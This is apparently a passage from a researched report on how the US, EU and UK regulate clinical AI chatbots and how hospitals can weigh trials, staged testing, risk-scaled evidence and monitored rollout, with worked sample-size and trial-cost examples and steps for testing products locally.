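Another American rule was meant to help buyers directly. Since January 2025, ONC, the federal office that certifies electronic record systems, has required vendors of certified systems to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data behind it, and how well it performed in validation, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Vendors must write the information in plain language and make it accessible to users (HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

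The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, often called model cards, to a nutrition label. The comparison is apt because a vendor whose tool performed poorly could still comply with the rule by publishing its figures.

On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes the model cards. The rule was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December, with a few provisions following on 1 January (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it still removed the model cards. The whole rule is expected to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

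The loss could matter most to the many hospitals that take whatever AI their record vendor offers. They can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, but a small hospital has much less bargaining power with Epic than a federal agency does.

### Europe asks for more, mostly later

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The regulation does not exempt software whose advice a doctor can check. Software that only stores or looks up general information is not a medical device, but a chatbot that writes advice about a particular patient does more than store or look up information.

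For devices in class IIa and above, an independent certification organisation called a notified body examines the maker's evidence before sale. Makers must also carry out a clinical evaluation and keep monitoring the product afterwards.

The regulation requires clinical benefit, but defines it broadly enough to include better diagnosis and better patient management. A manufacturer may therefore be able to satisfy a notified body without showing that any patient recovered sooner.

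The AI Act will add further duties for "high-risk" systems, including medical AI that a notified body must assess. Makers will have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and achieve suitable accuracy. Hospitals will have to monitor the systems and assign trained people to oversee them.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them by adopting an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744 (National Law Review). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Act lists triage of emergency patients among the stand-alone uses, so a triage chatbot might have to comply by the earlier date.

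Some of the duties may never apply to medical devices, because a separate European Commission proposal would remove these devices from the high-risk rules unless the Commission later put them back. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the July amendment, describes that proposal as still under negotiation.

### British rules and a British standard for benefit

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, said in March 2023 that a language model is probably a medical device if its developer builds, adapts or promotes it for a medical purpose. It considered a general-purpose model unlikely to qualify if the developer makes no medical claims for it.

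British medical device law still follows an older European system, which puts much decision-support software in class I. Manufacturers of class I devices declare their own compliance. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor products on the market and report serious incidents.

NHS buyers in England also use a standard questionnaire, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which covers clinical safety, data protection, security, links with other systems and ease of use, but not whether patients get better. Two national safety standards apply too, DCB0129 to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that installs the product. Under DCB0160, a hospital must record how the software could harm its patients and what it will do about each hazard, and a clinician with safety training must approve the result. The hospital therefore has to consider its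 own wards, but it can comply without testing the product on any local cases.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments are worth paying for, asks for more evidence. It last substantially revised its evidence standards framework for digital products in 2022, when it added AI. For products that help to diagnose, treat or triage patients, NICE wants studies showing that they work, evidence that the benefits appear in ordinary practice, and an agreed plan for tracking performance. Of all the bodies discussed here, NICE comes closest to asking for evidence that users make better decisions and patients benefit. But the framework is advisory, so an NHS hospital can buy a product that does not meet it.

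### Accreditors and a warning about chatbots

The Joint Commission inspects and accredits most American hospitals. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others, published guidance on responsible AI use. They advise hospitals to set up a governance structure, ask vendors how they validated a tool, check it for risks and bias in the local population, monitor it after installation, and report AI-related safety events confidentially. The guidance covers tools that the FDA exempts, which makes it more useful to a purchasing committee than device law. It is voluntary, and hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring it.

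ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates the safety of medical technology, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. In one of its tests, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrosurgical electrode over the patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns. ECRI recommends training staff, checking answers against expert sources and auditing the tools. Its ranking has no legal force and reflects expert judgement about what could go wrong, not a count of injured patients.

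| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Accuracy | Benefit to patients | Local validation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, exempt software | The criteria are, the advice is not | Vendor should describe test results | No | No | No |
| FDA, 510(k) devices | Yes | Equivalence to an existing product | Not usually | No | Reports of serious incidents |
| ONC disclosures, until 27 December | Yes | Vendor must disclose results | No | No | Vendor must describe its plans |
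| EU device law | Yes | Yes | Yes, broadly defined | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2027–28 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| UK device law | Yes | Must perform as claimed | Benefits must outweigh risks | No | Yes |
| NHS safety standards | Yes, in England | No | No | Hazard review only | Yes |
| NICE framework | No | Yes | Yes, for diagnosis, treatment and triage | Evidence from practice | Yes |
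| Joint Commission guidance | No | Ask the vendor | No | Yes | Yes |

### Three products under the same rules

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that a doctor consults | Not a device without medical claims | Not a device without medical claims | Not a device without medical claims |
| Reference tool for clinicians | Exempt if it meets the four criteria | Probably class IIa or higher if it advises on individual patients | Probably a device if it advises on individual patients, often class I |
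| Triage chatbot for patients | A device, though the FDA may not enforce its rules | Class IIa or higher, depending on the harm a wrong answer could cause | A device, possibly still class I |

No regulator requires evidence about a general chatbot before a doctor uses it on a patient's case. The doctor remains responsible for the decision, and the hospital can forbid or permit the practice. The position is less clear when a company sells a version to hospitals, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT for Healthcare, because its marketing may amount to a medical claim. An American product could still qualify for the exemption if it supports clinicians, shows its sources and avoids urgent decisions and images.

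A service like OpenEvidence seems to fit that exemption fairly well for routine treatment questions, but less well in an emergency department, where a doctor may have a minute to act. The FDA looks mainly at the maker's intended use, so it can treat a tool as suitable for unhurried use even when doctors use it in a hurry. No American body requires evidence that such a tool improves patients' outcomes, so the hospital has to decide whether to ask for it.

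Regulators have more power over the triage chatbot, because patients may not recognise bad advice. The FDA's discussion paper treats patient-facing functions as potentially riskier for this reason, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A triage chatbot has no single correct dose to calculate, so a buyer would learn much less from the kind of software testing that UpDoc submitted. A hospital would need to know how often real users with emergencies reach the right place for care. In the United States the hospital may have to ask for that evidence itself, and in England it can use NICE's framework to justify the request.

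Hospitals that build their own AI tools also fit awkwardly into current regulation. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, so that these tools are neither regulated like commercial devices nor left unregulated (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

### Would stricter rules help?

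There are good practical reasons for light rules. The Nairobi researchers would have needed a far larger trial to measure an effect on deaths and hospital admissions. If every vendor had to finish such a trial before selling a product, few would manage it while the model was still current. Innolitics argues that a study before launch tests only one fixed version of the product, while monitoring after launch can catch failures that nobody predicted. The company would benefit from lighter requirements before launch, but outdated evidence is a real problem.

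Strict rules can also push doctors towards less suitable products. A vendor that builds and markets a medical tool faces more regulation than one that sells a general chatbot and makes no medical claims. If regulation made medical tools slower to arrive or more expensive, more doctors would probably use general chatbots. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated regulatory system could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

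Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, also said the agency had added conditions that Congress never wrote into the statute (Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). They may be right about the law, but that does not establish whether the exempt products are safe.

The argument against light rules is that they don't require the monitoring that is supposed to make up for weaker evidence before release. The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about some devices in return for closer monitoring once they are in use, but it requires neither premarket evidence nor monitoring for software that is fully exempt. The ONC disclosures, which end this month, at least gave buyers of some of these tools a description of what the vendor had tested.

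It is also hard to show benefit through monitoring. The raw and adjusted results of the Nairobi trial of AI Consult pointed in opposite directions, so a clinic that simply installed the tool and counted treatment failures could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The burden on buyers is also very uneven. The university hospital in Brussels can test each new model before release, but a rural hospital with no data scientists probably can't. Hundreds of hospitals testing the same product would also repeat much of the same work. Independent organisations could run shared tests instead, an idea the FDA is considering, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That would spare hospitals much of the work of checking accuracy, but it would not find faults in a hospital's own data connection, like the fault in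 Brussels.

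## How much evidence should each clinical use require?

The law often requires little or no evidence, so a hospital usually has to set its own standard. Researchers, doctors and policy institutes have proposed four approaches: requiring, before wide use, a randomised trial that measures patients' health; making a product pass a series of tests; matching the evidence to the risk of each use; and starting early with close monitoring. A chatbot ranking is not enough evidence under any of them. The approaches differ mainly over the downsides of waiting and how much a hospital can learn from a tool already in use.

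### Trials before wide use

In *Nature Medicine* in April 2026, Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto called for more randomised and prospective studies, a focus on outcomes that matter to patients, and monitoring after release. As Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint* reports, they argue that accuracy on past or tightly controlled data does not guarantee that a tool works in the clinic, and that research funding may reward novelty over proof of clinical benefit. They do not want to stop adoption. According to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), Wiens sees a lot of promise in AI and wants evidence to guide its use.

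Others call for stronger evidence. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that in medicine it takes several high-quality randomised trials to establish that a treatment works, while AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, says that language models need prospective studies before doctors use them for critical diagnoses or treatment decisions. Ideally, these studies would be randomised and have independent reviewers assess patient outcomes.

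This position assumes that only a trial can show whether patients benefit, and the evidence from Nairobi and Kano supports that. It also assumes that trials are feasible, which they are, since *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* covers 54 randomised trials of various kinds of medical AI. Forty of them found a benefit on their main measure, but several of these positive results concerned intermediate measures, such as how much patients engaged with a program. Even a successful trial may therefore not show whether patients' health improved.

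The most serious objections concern size and time. Even the Nairobi trial was far too small to measure an effect on deaths and hospital admissions, and many trials already describe outdated models because of evaluation lag. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, add that medicine can also change during a trial. In 2016, for example, international guidelines redefined sepsis, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Their paper is about software that predicts risks, but they note that with a language model it is also harder to specify what the trial is testing, because the same question can produce different answers.

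These are good reasons not to require a large trial for every clinical use, but they do not show that a cheaper study can answer the same question.

### Passing one test at a time

In a staged evaluation, a product must pass a sequence of tests, each closer to real use than the last, before a hospital uses it more widely. The early tests are cheap and eliminate weak products, so only the products that pass them need the expensive later tests. The idea predates chatbots. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) proposed phases for medical AI, modelled on those for new drugs, in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*.

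Early stages can also catch problems that have nothing to do with the model. Fosset and colleagues describe software that detected diabetic eye disease as accurately as specialists in a large test on stored data. In Thai clinics, it rejected images because of poor lighting or timed out because of slow internet. A few days of testing in one clinic would probably have revealed these problems without a randomised trial.

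Raman and colleagues propose a version for language models, based on the task and outcome assumptions they used to analyse the Oxford experiment. The designers of a test list its assumptions once, on a short form called a BenchmarkCard. Each hospital then adds a column on whether those assumptions hold for its own planned use.

A card for the bruised-lung comparison might look like this if a hospital were thinking of recommending ChatGPT to patients it sends home with that injury. The questions are adapted from Raman and colleagues' example, and the answers are illustrative.

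| Question | The test | Does this hold for patients at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions? | Researchers, using web searches, health sites and guidelines | No, patients write their own |
| Do they contain all the necessary information? | Yes, they are general questions about the injury | Partly, since good advice may depend on a patient's age, medicines or other injuries |
| One message or a conversation? | One message | No, patients will ask follow-up questions |
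| Does the test treat the chatbot's answer as the final decision? | Yes, nobody had to act on it | No, the patient decides whether to come back |
| What does it measure? | Physicians' ratings of the text | No, the hospital wants patients to recover safely |

The first three rows are task assumptions. For these, the hospital would collect some real conversations, measure how far the chatbot's performance drops, and fix what it can. The last two rows are outcome assumptions, which the hospital would address only after those fixes. Staff would rank them by importance, check whether earlier research has settled any of them, and run a behavioural study or randomised trial on the important ones that remain.

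Testing assumptions in small studies can save much work. If a study showed that patients nearly always follow the chatbot's advice on when to return, the hospital could judge the chatbot by the quality of that advice. If patients often ignored it, the hospital would have to measure their decisions directly or change the service, perhaps by adding a reminder. Raman and colleagues also suggest a public database of tested assumptions, so that each hospital does not have to test every assumption itself.

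Raman and colleagues reply to critics who may say that all this costs too much that testing the task assumptions takes only a few samples from real use. That is true for common problems, since ten conversations would be enough to show that patients leave out information. But their formal test checks whether conversations in the benchmark and in real use follow the same distribution (H₀: P_B = P_D), and a small sample will often miss a real difference. A hospital should therefore not treat a passed test as proof that the two match, and Raman and colleagues also warn that passing is not sufficient.

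A bigger weakness is that the hospital decides when the remaining gap is small enough. A committee that is keen to buy the product could relax the standard at every stage and still report that the product had passed each one. The cards are also only a proposal so far, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what effect the cards will have.

### More evidence for riskier uses

A third view is that the evidence required should depend on what could go wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that helps surgeons identify anatomy during gallbladder removal, says that the evidence should get stronger as the software's output gets closer to an irreversible act. Software that labels recorded videos for teaching would need little evidence, while software that shows a surgeon where to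 cut would need a lot.

Topol would also require less evidence for some uses. He thinks many chatbot uses are easy to support because they extend an ordinary web search, and he sees strong support for administrative work such as summarising charts. Fosset and colleagues would let low-risk models with stable, independently confirmed performance go from a feasibility study to monitored use without a trial.

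Most people would accept the general principle, and regulators already use it. But to apply it, a hospital has to know in advance how risky a use is, and the same product often has several uses. A doctor may open OpenEvidence to find a paper and then ask it which drug to give. If the hospital approved it as a search tool, it would have chosen its evidence requirements for finding papers, not for choosing drugs.

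The evidence a hospital requires should also depend on how often it will use the tool. Suppose a note-drafting tool causes serious harm once in 50,000 notes, and a triage chatbot once in 1,000 conversations. The chatbot is 50 times as dangerous per use. But if the hospital produces a million notes and holds 5,000 triage conversations a year, the note-drafting tool would seriously harm about 20 patients a year and the chatbot about five.

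Tools that listen to a visit and write the note can reduce doctors' paperwork, but ICT&health reports concern that they could also change how clinicians process information. A doctor who writes up a case may notice that two symptoms don't fit the diagnosis, but could miss this when skimming a fluent draft. An error rate for the notes would not include such missed observations.

The rule also requires the most evidence where it can be hardest to get. Surgeons most want the gallbladder software to prevent major bile duct injury, but this injury is rare. The review concludes that proving a benefit will probably require comparative studies at several centres and long follow-up. A hospital that accepts no substitute for that proof may wait many years.

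### Starting early and watching closely

People who favour early use point to the shortcomings of current care. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) write that clinicians still treat the same condition in very different ways, despite decades of attempts at standardisation. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* recommends that regulators compare a new technology with care as it is now delivered, and set thresholds for each type of technology and clinical use. A tool that makes mistakes could still be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months or see nobody.

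The second premise is that delay also does harm. *The Contribution of Artificial Intelligence in Achieving the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)*, an article on eye care, asks, "What harm are we causing by not learning and rapidly adapting?" A 2025 opinion column in MedCity News predicts that medical liability will increasingly depend on whether hospitals took the opportunity to improve care with AI.

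Topol gives the best example of harmful delay. In 44 randomised trials, AI consistently helped doctors find more precancerous polyps during colonoscopy, yet it is still not part of standard practice. This supports quickly adopting tools that have already done well in trials, but not untested ones, for which Topol himself wants trials.

Poor care is not evidence for any particular remedy either. Bob Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, sees AI as a way to fix an inefficient system. Responding to him in The Nation (2026), doctors who treat many patients from marginalised communities worry that hopes for AI will distract from the economic crisis hurting their patients. If people go without care because they cannot afford it, a better chatbot may be a poor use of money.

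Early use also depends on monitoring that many hospitals don't carry out. ICT&health cites a 2025 study in which about 65% of American hospitals used predictive AI tools, but only two-thirds of those had assessed the tools' accuracy. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*, few institutions can say how badly a tool would have to perform before they reassessed it.

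Fosset and colleagues explain that a hospital can track deaths or errors after it installs a tool, but even good monitoring cannot show what would have happened without it. If errors rise in January, the cause could be the software, a flu outbreak or a shortage of nurses.

### What does it cost to wait?

The harm done by a delay depends on how long the product will last. In this hypothetical example, a group of clinics is considering a tool for its 100,000 visits a year. The tool is equally likely to cause one extra serious error per 1,000 visits, prevent one, or prevent three. Averaged over these possibilities, it would prevent one serious error per 1,000 visits, or 100 a year.

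If the clinics adopt the tool now and keep it for three years, they prevent 300 errors on average. Suppose they instead spend the first half-year on a trial that determines the tool's effect, and don't use the tool outside the trial. They can then reject it if it is harmful, which raises the average to (0 + 100 + 300)/3, or about 133 errors prevented a year. Over the remaining two and a half years, that comes to about 333.

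The clinics can do better with a randomised rollout, using the tool in a random half of visits during the first six months. This prevents another 25 errors on average while the clinics are still learning.

| Average number of serious errors prevented | Product lasts three years | Vendor replaces it after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 300 | 100 |
| Half-year trial, no other use meanwhile | 333 | 67 |
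| Randomised rollout to half of visits | 358 | 92 |

If the product lasts T years, immediate adoption prevents 100T errors and the randomised rollout prevents 25 + 133.3(T − 0.5). The two are equal when T is 1.25 years, and the rollout prevents more errors if the product lasts longer. The trial with no other use matches immediate adoption at two years.

The two options differ in risk, which the averages do not show. Immediate adoption has a one in three chance of causing 300 extra errors over three years. In the randomised rollout, a harmful tool would cause about 25 extra errors before the clinics stopped using it. A hospital that feels more responsible for errors it causes than for errors it fails to prevent could reasonably choose the randomised rollout, even for a product with a short life.

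The example also assumes that the tool is probably helpful. If the three possibilities were two extra errors, no effect or two fewer errors, immediate adoption would achieve nothing on average, while the rollout would still prevent 167 errors over three years. Much of the disagreement between enthusiasts and sceptics may therefore come from how helpful they expect untested tools to be.

Early use would match the rollout over three years if the clinics always switched off a harmful tool within 15 months, and it would do better if they acted faster. But to do this they would have to notice one extra error per 1,000 visits without a comparison group.

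### When the trial leaves doubt

Half a year may not be long enough to show whether the tool reduces serious errors. The rollout would include 25,000 visits with the tool and 25,000 without. If serious errors normally occur in 10 of every 1,000 visits, detecting a fall to 7 per 1,000 takes about 15,000 visits per group by the sample size formula used for the Nairobi trial, so the clinics would probably detect a reduction that large. Detecting a fall to 9 per 1,000 takes about 148,000 visits per group, far more than the rollout would include.

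The clinics must then decide what to do if the result is unclear. If they keep the tool whenever the estimate is favourable, however slightly, they prevent about 337 errors over three years. If they keep it only when the benefit is statistically significant, they prevent about 281, fewer than if they had adopted it without a trial. (Both figures treat visits as independent, which makes the trial look somewhat more precise than it would be.) The usual significance threshold protects patients from useless treatments, but here it would also lead the clinics to discard a modestly useful tool about four times in five. They should therefore agree on a decision rule before they see the data.

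The one-year column in the table is also based on the assumption that a trial's result applies only to the model version tested. This may be too pessimistic. Suppose the vendor replaces the model every year, and each new version either has the same effect as the tested one or has an effect drawn afresh from the three possibilities. The clinics don't know which, and they run no more trials. Over three years, the randomised rollout still beats immediate adoption if the chance of the same effect is above about 56%.

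### Trials with a replaceable model

Testing more than the model can keep a result valid for longer. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes treating the whole system as the intervention, including the users, the interface and the update procedure. The proposal would allow changes while the system is in use, including a switch to a newer language model or to another vendor's.

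Such a trial would measure the effect of a hospital's procedure for choosing, checking and using models over a period. Another hospital that copied the whole procedure could still have some confidence in it after the next model release. But the average result could hide the harm done by a bad version. If a tool prevented three errors per 1,000 visits for ten months and a faulty update then caused three per 1,000 for two months, the trial would show an average benefit of two errors prevented per 1,000 visits.

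Fosset and colleagues suggest using a platform trial to evaluate model versions separately. Researchers follow one master plan and can add or drop treatments during the trial, so new model versions could join as additional groups and old ones could leave. In their example of a sepsis tool, a corrected version first runs for seven days without clinicians seeing its output, and the hospital can pause the tool for a group of patients if its performance declines. But each version needs enough patients of its own, and even 50,000 visits were too few to determine whether one version had a small effect.

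*Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* warns that updating a system in the middle of a trial may endanger patients if nobody has validated the new version. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) reports a test of TrialGPT 2.0, which matches patients to clinical trials. It treats any substantive change to the underlying model, the prompts or the search component as a new version, which each site should validate again before clinical use. A hospital could combine the two approaches by running a long trial of the whole system and checking every new model before adding it. Rosenthal and colleagues themselves caution that for high-risk uses, and for systems that act with no human involved, the risks of constant change may outweigh the benefits.

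Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, take a mathematical approach and calculate what an old trial implies about a new model. Take a tool that warns clinicians about sepsis. For each type of patient, the researchers look for a model in the trial that gave the same output as the new one would. If that model was just as accurate, they use its patients' outcomes as the estimate. If it was less accurate, they use those outcomes as a lower limit, on the assumption that patients do no worse when the same alert comes from a more reliable tool. If no tested model gave that output, they have to allow for the best and worst possible outcomes. The result is a range,

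L(π) ≤ E[Y(π)] ≤ U(π)

where π is the new model and E[Y(π)] is the average patient outcome if clinicians use it.

The range can be very wide. Suppose the outcome is survival and the new model matches a tested one for 90% of patients. The other 10% could all live or all die, so they alone make the range ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to detect an effect of one in 1,000. Chatbots are harder to compare this way because two models rarely write the same words. Researchers would have to sort the answers into categories, such as AI Consult's green, yellow and red ratings, and assume that all advice in a category has the same effect.

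Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in a trial, which makes a match more likely and lets researchers check some of the assumptions. They also warn against upgrading on accuracy alone. In their simulation, one new model warns about the sickest patients, whom clinicians are already watching, and another warns about patients who would benefit more from attention. With the values they chose, the first model is right 62.5% of the time and 48% of its patients survive, while the second is right 47.5% of the time and 71% survive. Because the patients are simulated, this shows only that a less accurate model could lead to better survival.

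### When clinicians get used to a tool

A tool's effect can change as users gain experience with it, even if the model stays the same. Some users start to accept advice without checking it, some tire of alerts and ignore them, and others learn when the tool is trustworthy. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials, just over half of them medical, of software that advises people on decisions. Only 51 took into account that users' behaviour may change with experience.

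Wang and Baiocchi divide a tool's overall effect at a given time, τ, into two parts. The immediate effect, δ, is the effect when a clinician uses the tool for the first time. The habituation effect, Δ, is the further change from having used it up to that point, so τ = δ + Δ. Suppose a new tool prevents three errors per 1,000 visits, but after a year clinicians trust it so much that they miss four errors per 1,000 that they would once have caught. A short trial would show a clear benefit, even though the overall effect after a year is one extra error per 1,000 visits.

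They also define a skilling effect, which compares clinicians who have just lost the tool with clinicians who never had it. A hospital should know how these groups compare before an outage or a change of vendor. If doctors have become worse at working without the tool, withdrawing it will not by itself restore the old standard of care, so early use is harder to reverse than its supporters assume.

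Wang and Baiocchi would measure all of this by randomly assigning clinicians to have the tool throughout, never have it, start at different times or stop at different times. Their method assumes that the algorithm stays fixed, so it is hard to apply to a model that may be replaced. Staggered starts would still help after an update, because new and experienced users would be working with the same version on the same day. However, spreading the clinicians over more groups makes the estimates less precise.

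### Four uses under the four positions

The positions differ least on looking up references, where the clinician can open the source and the tool often replaces another search. They differ most on triage, where the user is a patient who may be seriously ill and a clinician may never see the answer. The entries below are inferred from each position's premises because its supporters have not always said what they would require for a particular use. "Acting without review" includes, for example, software renewing a prescription without a clinician checking it.

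| Use | Trials before wide use | Staged evaluation | Evidence scaled to risk | Early use with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up references | No trial for simple searches; a randomised trial if the answers guide treatment | A test on clinicians' real questions, then a study of whether they notice unsupported answers | A check of accuracy and citations | Use now, with regular checks on a sample of answers |
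| Drafting notes | A randomised trial that measures errors in care as well as time saved | A comparison of drafts with real visits, then a study of what clinicians miss when they edit | A local check for errors and omissions, with more evidence if the notes suggest treatment | Use now, with audits of drafts and a set error rate for stopping |
| Patient triage | A randomised trial with real patients that counts missed emergencies and needless visits | Tests with patients' own words, then a study of whether they follow the advice, then a trial if doubt remains | A supervised study with real patients, then a large comparative study | Limited release compared with current access to care, with clinicians reviewing conversations |
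| Acting without review | A large trial at several centres with patient outcomes | All the earlier stages, a period in which clinicians approve every action, then a randomised trial | The strongest evidence of the four uses, plus long follow-up for rare harms | A small start with reversible actions, a record of every action and an automatic stop |

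## How can a hospital test a product before and after buying it?

Some chatbots work inside the record system and answer clinicians' questions about a patient, such as when the last CT scan was or why a colleague stopped a drug. A hospital may never formally buy such a tool. *Activated, Not Audited* (Idem Labs, 2026), which argues for outside testing, estimates that 70 to 80% of hospital AI arrives as features switched on within an existing record contract. A hospital should therefore test a feature before switching it on, as it would before a purchase.

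### Write down the job and how staff do it now

The hospital should first state who will use the chatbot, for which questions and patients, and what the chatbot must not do. Duke University Health System in North Carolina has such limits for Scout, a chatbot that its innovation institute built. Scout answers questions about one patient at a time, links each claim to its source, and does not diagnose or recommend treatment, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

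Users may ask for more than that. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, a language model sorted 6,641 early questions and classified 567 of them (8.5%) as clinical reasoning and decision support. A hospital should decide in advance whether its chatbot will answer such questions, then test whether it behaves as intended.

The hospital also needs to measure current practice, in which clinicians search the record by hand, or it can only guess at the product's benefit. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) values the time saved by ChatEHR, a chatbot Stanford built itself, at about $2.2 million a year, assuming each question saves ten minutes. Duke timed its test tasks and found an average saving of 3.6 minutes. With that figure, Stanford's estimate would fall to about $800,000, although the tasks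 at the two hospitals differ.

### Check whether published results fit

A published study is useful to a buyer if its product, version, users, patients and questions resemble the buyer's own. In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, including Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, posted a preprint on Epic IP Insights, which summarises patients' records. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers studied 706 summaries from a seven-hospital health system, and their detection software flagged 11.79% of the facts it checked as hallucinations.

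| Tool | What researchers checked | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ChatEHR | 719 summaries | 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary |
| Duke's Scout | 70 trial tasks | 0.38 hallucinations and 0.34 inaccuracies per output |
| Epic IP Insights | 671 summaries | 11.79% of facts |

These figures do not show which tool is best, because the tasks and units differ and software did the counting. When Gao and colleagues checked their software's results by hand for five patients, the record supported 11 of the 17 claims it had flagged. The detector for IP Insights did better, agreeing with physicians on about 97% of 295 facts. If all the disagreements ran in one direction, the true error rate would be roughly 9% or 15%, depending on the direction. Even 9% is worrying, but Yesil Science does not report how many of the errors could have harmed a patient.

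The tool also drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat a lot, so the tool may not have missed much, but a buyer should test whether the unused notes contain anything important.

A product that works well for one use may not work well for another, even within the same hospital. In Stanford's early pilots, two-thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one-eighth of the shift summaries for nurses were.

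### Build a test set from local cases

The hospital should collect questions that its clinicians ask in practice and take patients in the order they arrive, so that nobody selects only the clear-cut cases. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends consecutive cases for this reason and warns against giving the model information from later in the patient's care. Each test case therefore needs a copy of the record as it stood when the clinician asked the question. Two clinicians can then agree on the right answer before they see the chatbot's.

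To estimate accuracy to within a margin m, the hospital needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

cases, where p is the expected accuracy. For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 3 points, that is 385 cases. A margin of 5 points takes only 139. The formula treats cases as independent, so each should come from a different patient.

Comparing two products on the same cases takes a different calculation. If Δ is the difference in accuracy that the hospital wants to detect, and d is the share of cases that exactly one product gets right, an 80% chance of detecting the difference with McNemar's test takes about

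n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − Δ²))² / Δ²

| Accuracy of the two products | Cases that only one gets right | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 85%, often wrong on the same cases | 13% | 405 |
| 90% and 85%, with unrelated errors | 22% | 690 |
| 90% and 88%, often wrong on the same cases | 12% | 2,350 |

A hospital that cannot test two such products on 2,350 cases should treat them as equally accurate and choose between them on other grounds, such as price or severe errors.

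Reviewers should count severe errors separately. Suppose the chatbot answers 350 of 385 questions correctly, and three of the 35 wrong answers are severe, such as a missed penicillin allergy. Its accuracy is 91%, but if staff ask 1,000 questions a week, they will get about eight severe errors in that time. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that a severe harm should be "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade", so better accuracy elsewhere could not make up for exceeding the limit. Even a test with no severe errors in 385 cases would be compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 128, by the rule of three.

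A second, smaller set of deliberately difficult cases can help find severe errors, as long as the hospital excludes it from the accuracy estimate. Stanford's reviewers found that ChatEHR's errors mostly involved the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, and the purpose of a care plan. Scout sometimes used old information that a newer note contradicted. The hospital could therefore include a patient whose blood thinner was stopped last week, or one whose allergy appears only in a letter from another hospital. It could also ask the product the same question in different words, since *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) lists consistent answers to reworded questions among the conditions for clinical use.

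### Run the chatbot silently

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on live cases but hides its output from the staff treating the patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months, software predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions and stored its predictions where clinicians could not see them.

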